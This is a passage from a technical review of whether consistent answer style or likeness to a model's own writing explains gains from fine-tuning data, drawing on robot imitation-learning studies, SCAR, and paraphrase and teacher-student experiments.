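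*Transcendence* (2024) shows that low temperatures can turn variety among demonstrators into an advantage. Chess models trained on the games of human players below a given rating could play better than the best of those players, but only at low temperatures. Players make different mistakes, so a model that mostly picks the most likely move avoids many of them, in effect taking a majority vote. This is an exception to Touvron and colleagues' argument that a model trained on demonstrations can do no better than the best writers. But a vote helps most when there is a right answer and people make different errors. A vote between two good styles only makes the output more uniform, and if most labellers share a bad habit, a low temperature makes the habit more common.

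Models sometimes refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes tests that sent each prompt to a model with five random seeds, which control the sampling. At a temperature of 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and compliance. At a temperature of 0, the figure was 5% to 12%, which the paper attributes to small variations in the computation and errors by the judge that classified the answers. The changes were concentrated among borderline prompts. Disagreement among labellers would produce this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence for that cause, because a model trained on one perfectly consistent labeller's data could also respond inconsistently to requests unlike those in its training data.

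### Evidence from robots

The nearest direct tests come from imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying people's demonstrations. Its basic method, behavioural cloning, is much like SFT, with a situation in place of the prompt and a movement in place of the next token. But robot models usually start with little or no pretraining, and a small error can make the robot drop an object or reach a position it has never seen. Both differences probably make inconsistency more harmful for robots than for language models.

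Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared demonstrations by one skilled operator with demonstrations by a mixed group. The operators steered simulated robot arms with smartphones. For three tasks, lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod, one dataset had 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator. The other had 300 by six operators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. A fourth task, passing a hammer between two arms, needed operators to work in pairs. Both datasets for that task had 300 demonstrations, and one of them came from two experienced operators. The researchers trained some models that were given only the current situation and others that also had a memory of recent steps. The table gives their success rates.

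| Task | Experienced, with memory | Mixed group, with memory | Experienced, no memory | Mixed group, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move can | 100% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Fit square nut | 84% | 78% | 79% | 53% |
| Pass hammer | 71% | 65% | 17% | 11% |

The mixed group's data were never better and often worse, even with 100 more demonstrations. On the can and nut tasks, giving the model a memory removed most or all of this gap. We would expect this if recent steps indicate whose way of doing the task the model is following, but memory also helped a great deal on the hammer task when both operators were experienced.

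Mandlekar and colleagues also, in effect, compared choosing among different movements with averaging them. Their standard model could propose up to five movements, with a probability for each, and then choose one. They replaced it with a model that predicted a single movement, which tends towards an average when demonstrators disagree. Some models received the objects' exact positions, and others relied on camera images.

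| Dataset | Positions: several options | Positions: one prediction | Images: several options | Images: one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, experienced | 84% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| Nut, mixed group | 78% | 58% | 77% | 61% |
| Hammer, experienced | 71% | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| Hammer, mixed group | 65% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

With experienced operators, models that made a single prediction did about as well as models that could represent several options. With the mixed group, the single-prediction models scored 15 to 38 points lower in three of the four comparisons and barely lower in the fourth. Averaging is therefore a real danger when demonstrators differ, and a model that can represent several options avoids much of it. Language models do this by design, since they give every possible next token its own probability.

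None of these comparisons isolates consistency, because the six operators differed in skill as well as style. The inexperienced pair took 357 steps on average to fit the nut, while the experienced operator who provided the 200 demonstrations took 151. A comparison using only experienced operators is more informative. The model with memory fitted the nut 67% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations by that one operator, and 66% when trained on 100 by the two experienced members of the mixed group. For the can, the figures were 97% and 99%. Adding a second skilled operator therefore did not measurably lower the success rate. But two people are too few to represent a large pool, they may have used similar techniques, and Belkhale and colleagues note that the two datasets share some demonstrations.

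The effect of mixed data depended on the model as much as on the demonstrators. Adding 100 demonstrations by the inexperienced pair to the 100 by the experienced pair raised the success rate at fitting the nut from 66% to 73% for the model with memory, but lowered it from 59% to 47% for the model without memory.

Belkhale and colleagues give a more general argument for consistent demonstrations. A dataset may contain any given situation only a few times. If the demonstrator acts unpredictably in that situation, even a very flexible model will struggle to learn how likely each action is from so few examples. They therefore recommend collecting data in which the demonstrator's actions have low entropy.

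They tested this with scripted demonstrators, whose skill is much easier to control than people's. In some datasets they added random disturbances to the robot's surroundings, and the script still responded correctly. In others they added random errors to the script's own actions. They matched the two kinds of noise so that the robot encountered equally varied situations, but only the second kind made the demonstrated actions inconsistent. One task was to steer a point around an obstacle. Averaged over all the noise levels they tried, models trained on 10 demonstrations succeeded 96% of the time with consistent actions and 84% with inconsistent ones. With 1,000 demonstrations, the figures were 97% and 93%. In a version of the nut task, at a matched noise level, the gap was about 12 points with 50 demonstrations and about 5 with 200.

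These experiments suggest that inconsistency does the most harm when data are scarce, as the counting argument predicts. If the same holds for language models, a consistent style would help a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations more than one trained on 50,000. But the noise in these experiments consisted of random errors around one correct action, which cancel out with enough data. Differences between two labellers' habits are not errors, and they don't cancel out in this way.

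The results for human demonstrators were less clear. Using data from Mandlekar and colleagues, Belkhale and colleagues measured how much operators' movements varied in similar situations and compared this with the success rates of models they trained on the same data. On the nut task, the inexperienced pair had the lowest variance (0.061), but their data produced the worst model, with a success rate of 2%. The single experienced operator had a higher variance (0.073) but provided twice as many demonstrations, and the resulting model succeeded 58% of the time. The researchers suspect that their measure did not capture larger differences in strategy, such as which part of the nut people grasped. The average length of the demonstrations, which largely reflects skill, correctly predicted the ranking on both tasks they examined.

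## Does a consistent style help when answer quality is held equal?

Robot operators who move differently tend to differ in skill too, and the same is probably true of people who write answers. To isolate the effect of style, researchers need sets of answers to the same prompts that are about equally good but differ in how consistent their style is. Li and colleagues built such sets for *SCAR* (ACL 2025) and concluded that, at similar quality, answers in a more consistent style produce a better model. Their results favour the more consistent sets, but consistency was not the only difference between the sets.

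### Three versions of each answer

The researchers started with human answers to 10,000 coding questions from Stack Exchange and to the 1,000 LIMA prompts. A chat model then wrote two more answers to each prompt. For the "referenced" answer, the model saw the human answer and was told to keep its meaning but pretend never to have seen it. For the "direct" answer, it saw only the prompt. The researchers did this separately with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and with the 70-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, using the weaker models to see what happens when quality falls.

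One prompt in LIMA is a question about why FIFA, football's governing body, opposes instant replay. The human answer opens with three reasons in separate short paragraphs: uncertainty is part of the game, many countries lack the technology, and replays would slow the play. GPT-3.5's rewrite gives the same reasons in the same order, but in one paragraph with connecting phrases such as "Additionally" and "Another factor is". GPT-3.5's direct answer to the prompt has much the same style as the rewrite, but some of its content differs, including a point about the rule changes that replay would require.

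The two steps between the versions correspond to the two parts of style. In the first step, a machine rewrites the human answers, which should change their linguistic form but not their content, so this step should show the effect of more consistent form. In the second, the machine writes its own answers, which keep its form but have more predictable content, so this step should show the effect of more consistent instructional surprisal. The prompts and the number of examples are the same in every version.

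Some rewrites changed the content of the original. Li and colleagues therefore dropped every prompt where the perplexity of at least one rewrite differed too much from that of the human answer. This left 944 coding prompts and 407 from LIMA.

The filter can't catch every change. The human answer about FIFA is nearly 300 words long, and it also quotes FIFA's president and describes the history of goal-line technology. The rewrite omits almost all of this and is just over 100 words long, and the direct answer is about 75. In this example, the first step changed the answer's length and how much information it contained, as well as its form.

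### How they measured the two parts of style

The main measure of form is the type-token ratio of an answer's function words, such as "the", "of" and "because". This is the number of different function words divided by the total number of function words. "The cat sat on the mat by the door" has five function words, three of them different, so its ratio is 60%. The researchers calculated the ratio for each answer and then its standard deviation across the dataset, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. A small standard deviation means the answers use function words in a similar way.

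The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" keep recurring. A dataset that mixes long and short answers therefore tends to have a large spread even if one person wrote all of it.

For instructional surprisal, the researchers used Llama-3-8B to compute the perplexity of each answer given its prompt, and again took the standard deviation. But perplexity rises with unusual wording as well as unusual content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* that a model may assign a high loss to an example answer because of harmless differences in format, tone or reasoning style.

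Li and colleagues tested how much the two parts of style overlap. When they predicted the perplexity of LIMA answers from features of content and form, the content features had an average weight of 1.193 and the form features 0.236. In another test, they reported that content words explained 283.67% of the variance in perplexity and function words 4.01%. The first test is easier to interpret, because a share of variance can't normally exceed 100%. Both tests suggest that perplexity reflects mostly content, with some influence from form.

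### Results with GPT-3.5's answers

The researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a base model for programming, on the coding answers and measured its average pass@1 across tests in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the answers to the LIMA prompts and measured its length-controlled win rate against a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on 2,500 AlpacaEval instructions. They also had GPT-4 grade 100 training answers from each dataset for helpfulness and correctness.

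| Prompts and version | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, human | 24.23 | 0.33 | 3.29 | 3.70 | 26.56% pass@1 |
| Code, referenced | 8.16 | 0.33 | 3.44 | 3.70 | 29.82% pass@1 |
| Code, direct | 8.14 | 0.30 | 3.32 | 3.45 | 31.00% pass@1 |
| LIMA, human | 20.49 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 4.14 | 1.93% win rate |
| LIMA, referenced | 18.43 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.64% win rate |
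| LIMA, direct | 16.06 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 5.67% win rate |

The results improve at every step, while the quality scores change little. The first step for code is the best evidence that consistent form helps. Rewriting cut the spread of the type-token ratio by two thirds, and pass@1 rose by 3.3 points. The spread of perplexity and the correctness score didn't change, and average perplexity only went from 1.85 to 1.84. Pass@1 measures whether code passes tests, so a judge's taste can't explain the gain. Pass@10 also rose, from 41.63% to 46.89%, so the more uniform training answers didn't make repeated attempts less useful.

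The evidence that consistent surprisal helps is weaker for code. The spread of perplexity fell only from 0.33 to 0.30 in the second step, and nearly all of the gain in average pass@1 came from Python, where the score rose from 28.58% to 33.00%. Scores rose slightly for C++ and fell slightly for Java and JavaScript.

For the LIMA prompts, the second step cut the spread of perplexity by more than half. But it also cut the spread of the type-token ratio by 2.4 points, slightly more than the first step did. So the two steps don't separate form from surprisal as cleanly as intended, at least on the main measure of form.

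Part of the improvement in code came from avoiding a drop in performance. A public leaderboard gives CodeLlama-7B a Python score of 29.98% before any fine-tuning. Training on 944 human answers lowered this to 23.45%, and training on GPT-3.5's rewrites of them lowered it to 28.58%. Only training on the direct answers raised the score above the leaderboard figure. Li and colleagues attribute the low score for human answers mainly to the dataset's small size.

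### What happened with 10,000 coding examples

The researchers also trained CodeLlama-7B on answers to all 10,000 coding prompts, without the perplexity filter. These are the results for the human answers and GPT-3.5's two versions:

| Version | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22.27 | 1.41 | 3.34 | 3.57 | 31.65% | 46.63% |
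| Referenced | 7.95 | 0.31 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 31.66% | 48.82% |
| Direct | 7.75 | 0.28 | 3.55 | 3.50 | 35.11% | 49.68% |

Rewriting greatly reduced both kinds of variation, but pass@1 stayed the same and pass@10 rose by only about two points. The same step had helped with 944 examples, which fits the earlier argument that inconsistency does the most harm when data are scarce.

The direct answers were barely more consistent than the rewrites on either measure and scored slightly lower for quality, yet they raised pass@1 by 3.5 points. Something other than measured consistency or quality must have made them better training data.

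In a rough comparison, a small uniform dataset did about as well on coding as a mixed one ten times its size. The 944 direct answers from GPT-3.5 gave a pass@1 of 31.00%, and the 10,000 human answers, from many Stack Exchange users, gave 31.65%. On open questions, the small uniform set did better. The 407 direct answers to LIMA prompts gave a win rate of 5.67%, compared with 2.29% for all 1,000 human answers.

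### How consistent were LIMA's human answers?

Zhou and colleagues tried to give LIMA a uniform style, so it is worth seeing how its human answers compare with a machine's. Li and colleagues calculated five further measures of form. One of them, MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio falls to a set level, so it depends less on length than the ratio itself. These are the standard deviations for the 407 LIMA prompts that passed the filter:

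| Measure | Human | GPT-3.5 referenced | GPT-3.5 direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 20.49 | 18.43 | 16.06 |
| MTLD | 4.38 | 6.04 | 5.31 |
| Words per sentence | 49.18 | 21.36 | 17.04 |
| Punctuation marks | 63.70 | 10.73 | 9.33 |
| Readability score | 27.98 | 19.25 | 21.00 |
| Layout features per sentence | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The human answers vary more than both machine versions on five of the six measures, so LIMA is probably not a good example of what uniform writing can achieve. This result is also consistent with the limited reach of Zhou and colleagues' house style.

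Some of the difference probably comes from length. Longer answers have more punctuation marks, and the human answers averaged 64.54 while the rewrites averaged 14.27. The spreads are 99% and 75% of these averages, a much smaller gap. The human answers are more consistent than GPT-3.5's when measured by MTLD, which corrects for length.

The same measures are even harder to interpret for code. Li and colleagues count an average of 124 words per sentence in human Stack Exchange answers, presumably because they treat blocks of code as prose. A fall in the spread may therefore partly reflect how much code the answers contain. The rewrites also had a much lower average type-token ratio, 32% instead of 62%, which suggests that GPT-3.5 added explanations to answers that had few words. Models may learn more from code with explanations, regardless of how consistent the style is.

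### Consistent but poor answers

Li and colleagues conclude that a consistent style can't make up for a large loss of quality. Llama-2-13B's direct coding answers were far more consistent than the human ones, with a type-token spread of 8.86 instead of 24.23, but scored only 1.85 for helpfulness and 1.70 for correctness. A model trained on them had a pass@1 of 26.42%, slightly below the 26.56% for one trained on human answers. With all 10,000 prompts, the gap was much larger, at 25.13% against 31.65%.

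But smaller losses of quality did no visible harm. Llama-2-70B's direct coding answers scored 2.71 for correctness, well below the 3.54 for its rewrites, and still produced a slightly better model, with a pass@1 of 30.89% instead of 29.82%. On open questions, Llama-2-13B's direct answers had the worst quality scores of any version and almost the highest win rate:

| Answers to the 407 LIMA prompts | Average perplexity | Spread of perplexity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Win rate |
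|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.42 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 4.14 | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, referenced | 4.02 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.64% |
| Llama-2-70B, referenced | 3.51 | 1.45 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 3.96% |
| Llama-2-13B, referenced | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.77% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 2.51 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Llama-2-70B, direct | 2.09 | 0.42 | 3.85 | 4.22 | 6.25% |
| Llama-2-13B, direct | 2.06 | 0.38 | 3.29 | 3.48 | 6.22% |

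The last two rows are the most puzzling. The two sets are about equally consistent, and GPT-4 graded the 70-billion-parameter model's answers clearly higher, but the models trained on the two sets tied. Quality may matter only below some minimum, and the weaker model's answers may have met it on LIMA prompts but not on coding. Or the judge, Llama 3 70B, may have rewarded an assistant-like manner more than substance. GPT-4's grades may also be unreliable, since they come from a language model and cover only 100 answers per dataset.

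Training on all 1,000 prompts gave a slightly less surprising result, because the better answers had an advantage. The win rate was 8.14% with Llama-2-70B's direct answers and 6.80% with Llama-2-13B's. Both are far above the 2.29% for the human answers, even though GPT-4 graded the human answers as more helpful and correct than Llama-2-13B's.

### Average perplexity fell as well

The table above also makes it hard to credit consistency with the higher win rates, because the seven datasets rank in the same order by average perplexity as by spread of perplexity. The win rate has a correlation of −0.96 with the average and −0.93 with the spread, a difference too small to be meaningful with only seven datasets. The results could equally be explained by Llama-3-8B learning best from answers it already finds predictable, whether or not they are alike.

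Average perplexity and its spread also tend to fall together for a mathematical reason. Perplexity can't go below 1, so the closer the average is to 1, the less room there is for variation. The amount by which average perplexity exceeded 1 was 56% lower for GPT-3.5's direct answers than for the human ones, and the spread was 58% lower. Relative to how far their average was above 1, the direct answers were hardly more uniform than the human ones.

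Other research gives reasons to take average perplexity seriously as a rival explanation. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested how language models rewrite personal narratives. The original texts had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, an older model used as a neutral yardstick. Rewriting lowered it to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison of original, rephrased and freshly generated answers, and the originals again had the highest average perplexity.

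In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to improve it more, across many tasks and models. Average answer length was a weaker predictor. This is also only a correlation, but it concerns average perplexity rather than how much perplexity varies between answers. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts fine-tuning results before training, uses the average and the standard deviation of token losses as separate inputs. Separating average from spread would have been useful in *SCAR* too, although *TuneAhead* measures the standard deviation across tokens rather than whole answers.

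Having a single model rewrite everything doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both who wrote the initial response and who rewrote its reasoning. Rewrites by a teacher model lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, regardless of who wrote the initial response. Who does the rewriting evidently matters, perhaps because some rewriters' writing is more familiar to the model being trained.

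### What the experiment says about labellers

*SCAR* compares varied human writing with consistent machine writing, so it can't separate the effect of consistency from the effect of machine authorship. It doesn't compare one human writer with many, or a group that has a style guide with a group that doesn't. The gains from rewriting therefore don't show how much a developer would save by employing fewer labellers.

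The researchers could have run a better test with the data they already had. GPT-3.5's and Llama-2-70B's rewrites of LIMA answers had similar quality scores, and the models trained on them had win rates of 3.64% and 3.96%. Training another model on half of each set, with the same prompts, would have kept the answers machine-written and increased only the variety of styles. A win rate well below both figures would have been good evidence that mixing writers hurts performance.

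The win rates also come from weak models. Even the best model trained on the filtered prompts lost more than 93% of its comparisons with GPT-4, after the correction for length. The win rate nearly tripled, from 1.93% to 5.67%, and with 2,500 instructions that change is too large to be due to the choice of test prompts alone. But Li and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Their figures also don't show whether consistency would still help a model already close to its rival, as a commercial developer's would be.

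### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the three-version experiment on a base model from 2025 or 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues tested *SCAR*'s automatic method of selecting consistent examples, but on two models from 2024 that had already been fine-tuned as assistants. The method beat random selection in four of six comparisons and lost in two, with average benchmark scores ranging from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher than random selection's.

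Two more recent papers reach different conclusions about how much consistency matters. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) found that training on a mixture of forward and reverse reasoning examples gave worse results than training on either kind alone. The paper suggests that the mixture gives the model conflicting signals, and that consistency partly explains why small reasoning datasets can outperform larger ones. But forward and reverse examples teach the model to do different things, which is a larger conflict than presenting the same answer in two ways.

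*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) treats style as a minor concern for base models because learning it does little for task performance but is generally harmless and fairly easy. Reasoning models are different because extensive earlier training has given them distinctive styles. The paper therefore proposes that the teacher write the skill-related parts of a demonstration and the student write the stylistic parts. This makes the answers more like the student's own writing, which is a different aim from making them more like one another.

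## Is the gain due to consistency, or to likeness to the model's own writing?

Answers written by one machine resemble one another, which is why Li and colleagues think they make good training data. They are also closer than most human writing to what the model being trained would produce, and this familiarity could explain the same results. The difference matters to anyone who employs labellers, because people can learn to write alike by following a style guide, but they would probably find it much harder to write like a particular language model.

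### Average and spread

Perplexity can put a number on each explanation. Let P₁ to P_N be the perplexities of a dataset's N answers, each measured with the model to be trained, before any fine-tuning. Their average and spread are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (P_i - \mu)^2}$$

A low mean perplexity (μ) means that the answers are familiar to the model, and a low standard deviation (σ) means that they are about equally predictable. Suppose every answer in a uniform dataset has a perplexity of 6, while in a mixed dataset half the answers have a perplexity of 2 and half have 6. The uniform dataset has μ = 6 and σ = 0, and the mixed one has μ = 4 and σ = 2. The uniform dataset should train the better model if the gain comes from consistency, and the mixed one should if it comes from familiarity.

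Both σ and μ are imperfect measures. A terse answer and a chatty one can have the same perplexity, so a low σ doesn't guarantee that the answers are similar in style. μ depends on the model, since the same answer can have low perplexity under one model and high perplexity under another.

Familiarity could help because training changes the model less on tokens it already expects. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A greeting that the model expects with 5% probability is therefore raised 19 times as much as one it expects with 95% probability (0.95 versus 0.05). An unfamiliar style causes larger changes overall, and these may disturb abilities the model already had.

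Perfect familiarity would be useless, though. If the answers are random samples of the model's own writing, the average update is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

A useful demonstration has to contain something that the model wouldn't reliably write by itself, such as a correct solution.

### Human answers in a model's words

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) made an early case for familiarity in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat, both already trained as assistants, on school maths (GSM8K), competition algebra, commonsense questions (ECQA) and two sets of coding problems. For each task they compared human-written solutions with solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4's solutions gave higher accuracy than the human ones in all ten combinations of model and task.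 On algebra, for example, Mistral scored 30.2% after training on GPT-4's solutions and 20.6% after training on the human ones.

GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, but the extra detail does not seem to explain the gain. Mistral's accuracy was only 23.9% when the researchers had GPT-4 write even longer step-by-step solutions.

The researchers then removed the stronger model. They gave Mistral two of its own correct answers as examples and had it rewrite the human solutions in that style. They trained Mistral only on the rewrites whose final answers passed an automatic check.

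| Task | Accuracy with human answers | Accuracy with Mistral's rewrites | Share of rewrites kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4% | 51.0% | 73.7% |
| Algebra | 20.6% | 19.6% | 24% |
| ECQA | 68.0% | 69.0% | 91.2% |

On GSM8K the rewrites did clearly better, even though there were fewer of them. So few algebra rewrites passed the check that a fairer comparison is with human answers to the same 240 or so problems. Mistral scored 17.4% when trained on those answers and 2.2 points more when trained on the rewrites, a gain of about 17 of the 752 test questions. On ECQA the gain was 10 questions in 1,000. One model did all the rewriting, so it probably made the answers more alike as well as more familiar.

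Another of their experiments better separates consistency from likeness to the model's own writing. GPT-4 or Claude wrote answers and then paraphrased them, and the researchers sorted the versions into a low-perplexity dataset and a high-perplexity one. Trained on GPT-4's algebra answers, Mistral scored 30.3% with the low-perplexity dataset (average 2.10) and 23.1% with the high-perplexity one (average 4.66). The low-perplexity version led to higher scores in all 12 such comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points. The same model wrote both versions, so the number of writers can't explain the difference. The comparison gives only average perplexities, not their spread, so the high-perplexity answers may still have varied more. Unusual wording may also make a paraphrase less clear.

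Ren and colleagues also tried to make answers both familiar and correct by having GPT-4 fix the mistakes in drafts by Mistral or Llama 2, changing as little as possible. The accuracies below are averages over the five tasks, calculated from their results.

| Model trained | Training answers | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Its own drafts, corrected | 2.47 | 46.8% |
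| Mistral | Llama 2's drafts, corrected | 3.51 | 46.9% |
| Mistral | GPT-4's own answers | 3.81 | 46.8% |
| Llama 2 | Its own drafts, corrected | 2.75 | 33.2% |
| Llama 2 | Mistral's drafts, corrected | 3.32 | 32.2% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4's own answers | 3.58 | 31.8% |

For Llama 2, accuracy rises slightly as perplexity falls, but for Mistral it doesn't change. The researchers expected the corrected drafts to be worse in substance than GPT-4's answers, so familiarity may have made up for lower quality. Familiarity may also stop mattering once answers are fairly predictable.

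### Familiar but wrong

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, ran a similar test on base models. They trained Gemma-2-2B on competition maths solutions written by the much larger Gemma-2-27B, a chat model from Google. The small model scored 17% when trained on human solutions, 23% when trained on machine solutions that reached the right answer, and still 19% when trained on machine solutions that all reached a wrong answer.

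Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to familiarity and partly to the correct steps that many wrong solutions contain. To test familiarity, they had the large model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. But the paraphrases lowered perplexity by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems too little to explain a seven-point gain. Paraphrasing may also have helped by making the solutions more uniform or clearer. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity and training loss are indirect measures of closeness. The reported accuracies are also each model's best during training, on a test of 500 problems, so differences of two or three points are not very reliable.

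Another part of the study varied quality while keeping familiarity almost constant. The researchers mixed the large model's correct solutions with thoroughly flawed ones it had also written, which contained invented formulas and false lemmas. The small model's loss at the start of training was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture, compared with 0.86 for human solutions. But accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. The small model could learn from familiar solutions with some errors, but familiarity didn't compensate for serious flaws.

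### Data fitted to the student

If unfamiliar style is the problem, splitting the writing between teacher and student should help. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* does this with a method called TESSY. The student is Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that writes a long passage of thinking before its final answer, and the teacher is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

The two models take turns writing each answer. The student begins, typically with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see", and writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier cuts the text where it moves from style to substance. The teacher continues from there, and another classifier cuts its text where it moves from substance to stylistic words such as "wait" or "but". The models alternate until the thinking ends, and then the student writes the final answer. The classifiers learned to tell style from substance from passages in which the teacher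 had marked the stylistic phrases.

The researchers applied TESSY to 3,000 science questions and kept only the correct answers. Qwen3-8B scored 60.16% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, before training. Training on the TESSY answers raised the score by 2.72 points, while training on answers written by the teacher alone lowered it by 5.11 points. The gap was larger with 80,000 programming answers. On OJBench, a set of contest problems, the score rose from 18.75% to 25.43% with TESSY and fell to 8.73% with the teacher's answers.

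This is hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency matters most. The teacher's answers did harm even though one model wrote them all, while TESSY's answers helped despite switching repeatedly between two models.

The researchers showed the teacher, GPT-OSS, an example of the writing of the student, Qwen3-8B, and told it to match the style. GPT-OSS's final answers closely resembled the student's, but training on its responses still severely damaged Qwen3-8B's performance. The researchers suspect that a prompt can't easily control the style of the long thinking passage, which makes up most of the text.

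Length may explain some of TESSY's advantage. Its answers were about 7,600 tokens shorter on average than the teacher's, and the tests allowed Qwen3-8B at most 40,000 tokens of reasoning. A student that learned to reason at the teacher's length could have reached that limit before it answered.

Familiar wording wasn't enough to improve performance either. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B was given the teacher's solution and then wrote the whole answer, including the thinking, in its own words. Training on these answers lowered its OJBench score to 14.22%. The researchers warn that this method can introduce shortcuts, presumably because a model given the solution may skip the reasoning needed to find it.

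The best evidence for familiarity comes from a smaller experiment that trained two student models on both their own and each other's data. The researchers made one TESSY dataset with Qwen3-8B as the student and another with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the same family. On OJBench, Qwen3-8B scored 1.94 points lower with the larger model's data than with its own, and the larger model scored 2.8 points lower with Qwen3-8B's. If one dataset had been better, or more consistent, both students should have scored higher with it. The differences are small, however, and come from a single benchmark.

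The penalty for unfamiliar data also depends on how much training the student has already had. Qwen3-8B-Base, the base version of the student, improved whether it was trained on the teacher's answers or on TESSY's. Training on TESSY's answers gave a score only 0.43 points higher on OJBench, but 7.09 points higher on another coding benchmark. For a developer who starts from a base model, an unfamiliar style is therefore more likely to reduce the benefit of training than to make the model worse.

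### When the strongest teacher isn't the best one

Familiarity can be hard to recognise from results alone, as a September 2026 study shows. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason about long documents, using the same prompts with three different teachers. They tested teachers and students on CL-bench, where a model must apply the rules and facts in a document and satisfy every item on a checklist. The student scored 13.7% before training.

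| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median thinking (tokens) | Student's median thinking (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher but produced the weakest student, though that student trailed GLM-5.2's by only 0.1 points, or about two of the 1,899 tasks. The best student learned from a model in its own family, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

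Wu and colleagues explain the result by length instead. Each student copied the length of its teacher's thinking, and the Qwen teacher's thinking is about twice as long as the others'. They suggest that Kimi-K3 can do well with brief thinking because it is more capable, while its student learned to be brief without becoming as capable. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who refuses to answer personal questions. Kimi-K3's student used 155 tokens of thinking and missed that rule, while the Qwen teacher's student used 408 and noticed it.

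Reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewarded the students' own answers for passing the checklist, almost removed the difference between two of the students on this benchmark. The one first trained on GLM-5.2's answers reached 24.5%, and the one first trained on the Qwen teacher's answers reached 24.6%.

### The missing experiment

To separate consistency from familiarity, researchers would need four kinds of dataset, with the same prompts and equally correct answers of similar length. Existing studies fill three of the four cells:

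| | Familiar answers | Unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent style | Low-perplexity paraphrases by one model | High-perplexity paraphrases by one model; GPT-OSS's answers for Qwen3-8B |
| Mixed styles | No direct test | Human answers from websites and crowds |

To create all four combinations of consistent or mixed and familiar or unfamiliar style, an editor could rewrite 1,000 good answers in eight styles. The four styles with the lowest average perplexity under the base model would count as familiar and the other four as unfamiliar. Each consistent dataset would use one style throughout, and each mixed dataset would draw at random on all four styles in its group. That makes eight consistent datasets and two mixed ones, or ten training runs before any repeats. Averaging over the consistent runs in each group would keep the merits of one style from being mistaken for a benefit of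 consistency.

Let A be the resulting accuracy, with the letters C and M for consistent and mixed, and F and U for familiar and unfamiliar. The two effects are

$$\text{consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{CF} - A_{MF}) + (A_{CU} - A_{MU})\right]$$

$$\text{familiarity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{CF} - A_{CU}) + (A_{MF} - A_{MU})\right]$$

The two differences in the consistency formula are also worth comparing, because mixing styles may do little harm when the model already knows them all, but more when it has to learn each one from a few hundred examples.

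Most published comparisons of human and machine answers change consistency and likeness to the model's own writing at the same time. The paraphrase and TESSY experiments come closer to changing only likeness, and they suggest that it matters. Hardly any comparison changes only consistency. Studies that combine several teachers come closest, but different teachers also differ in skill.

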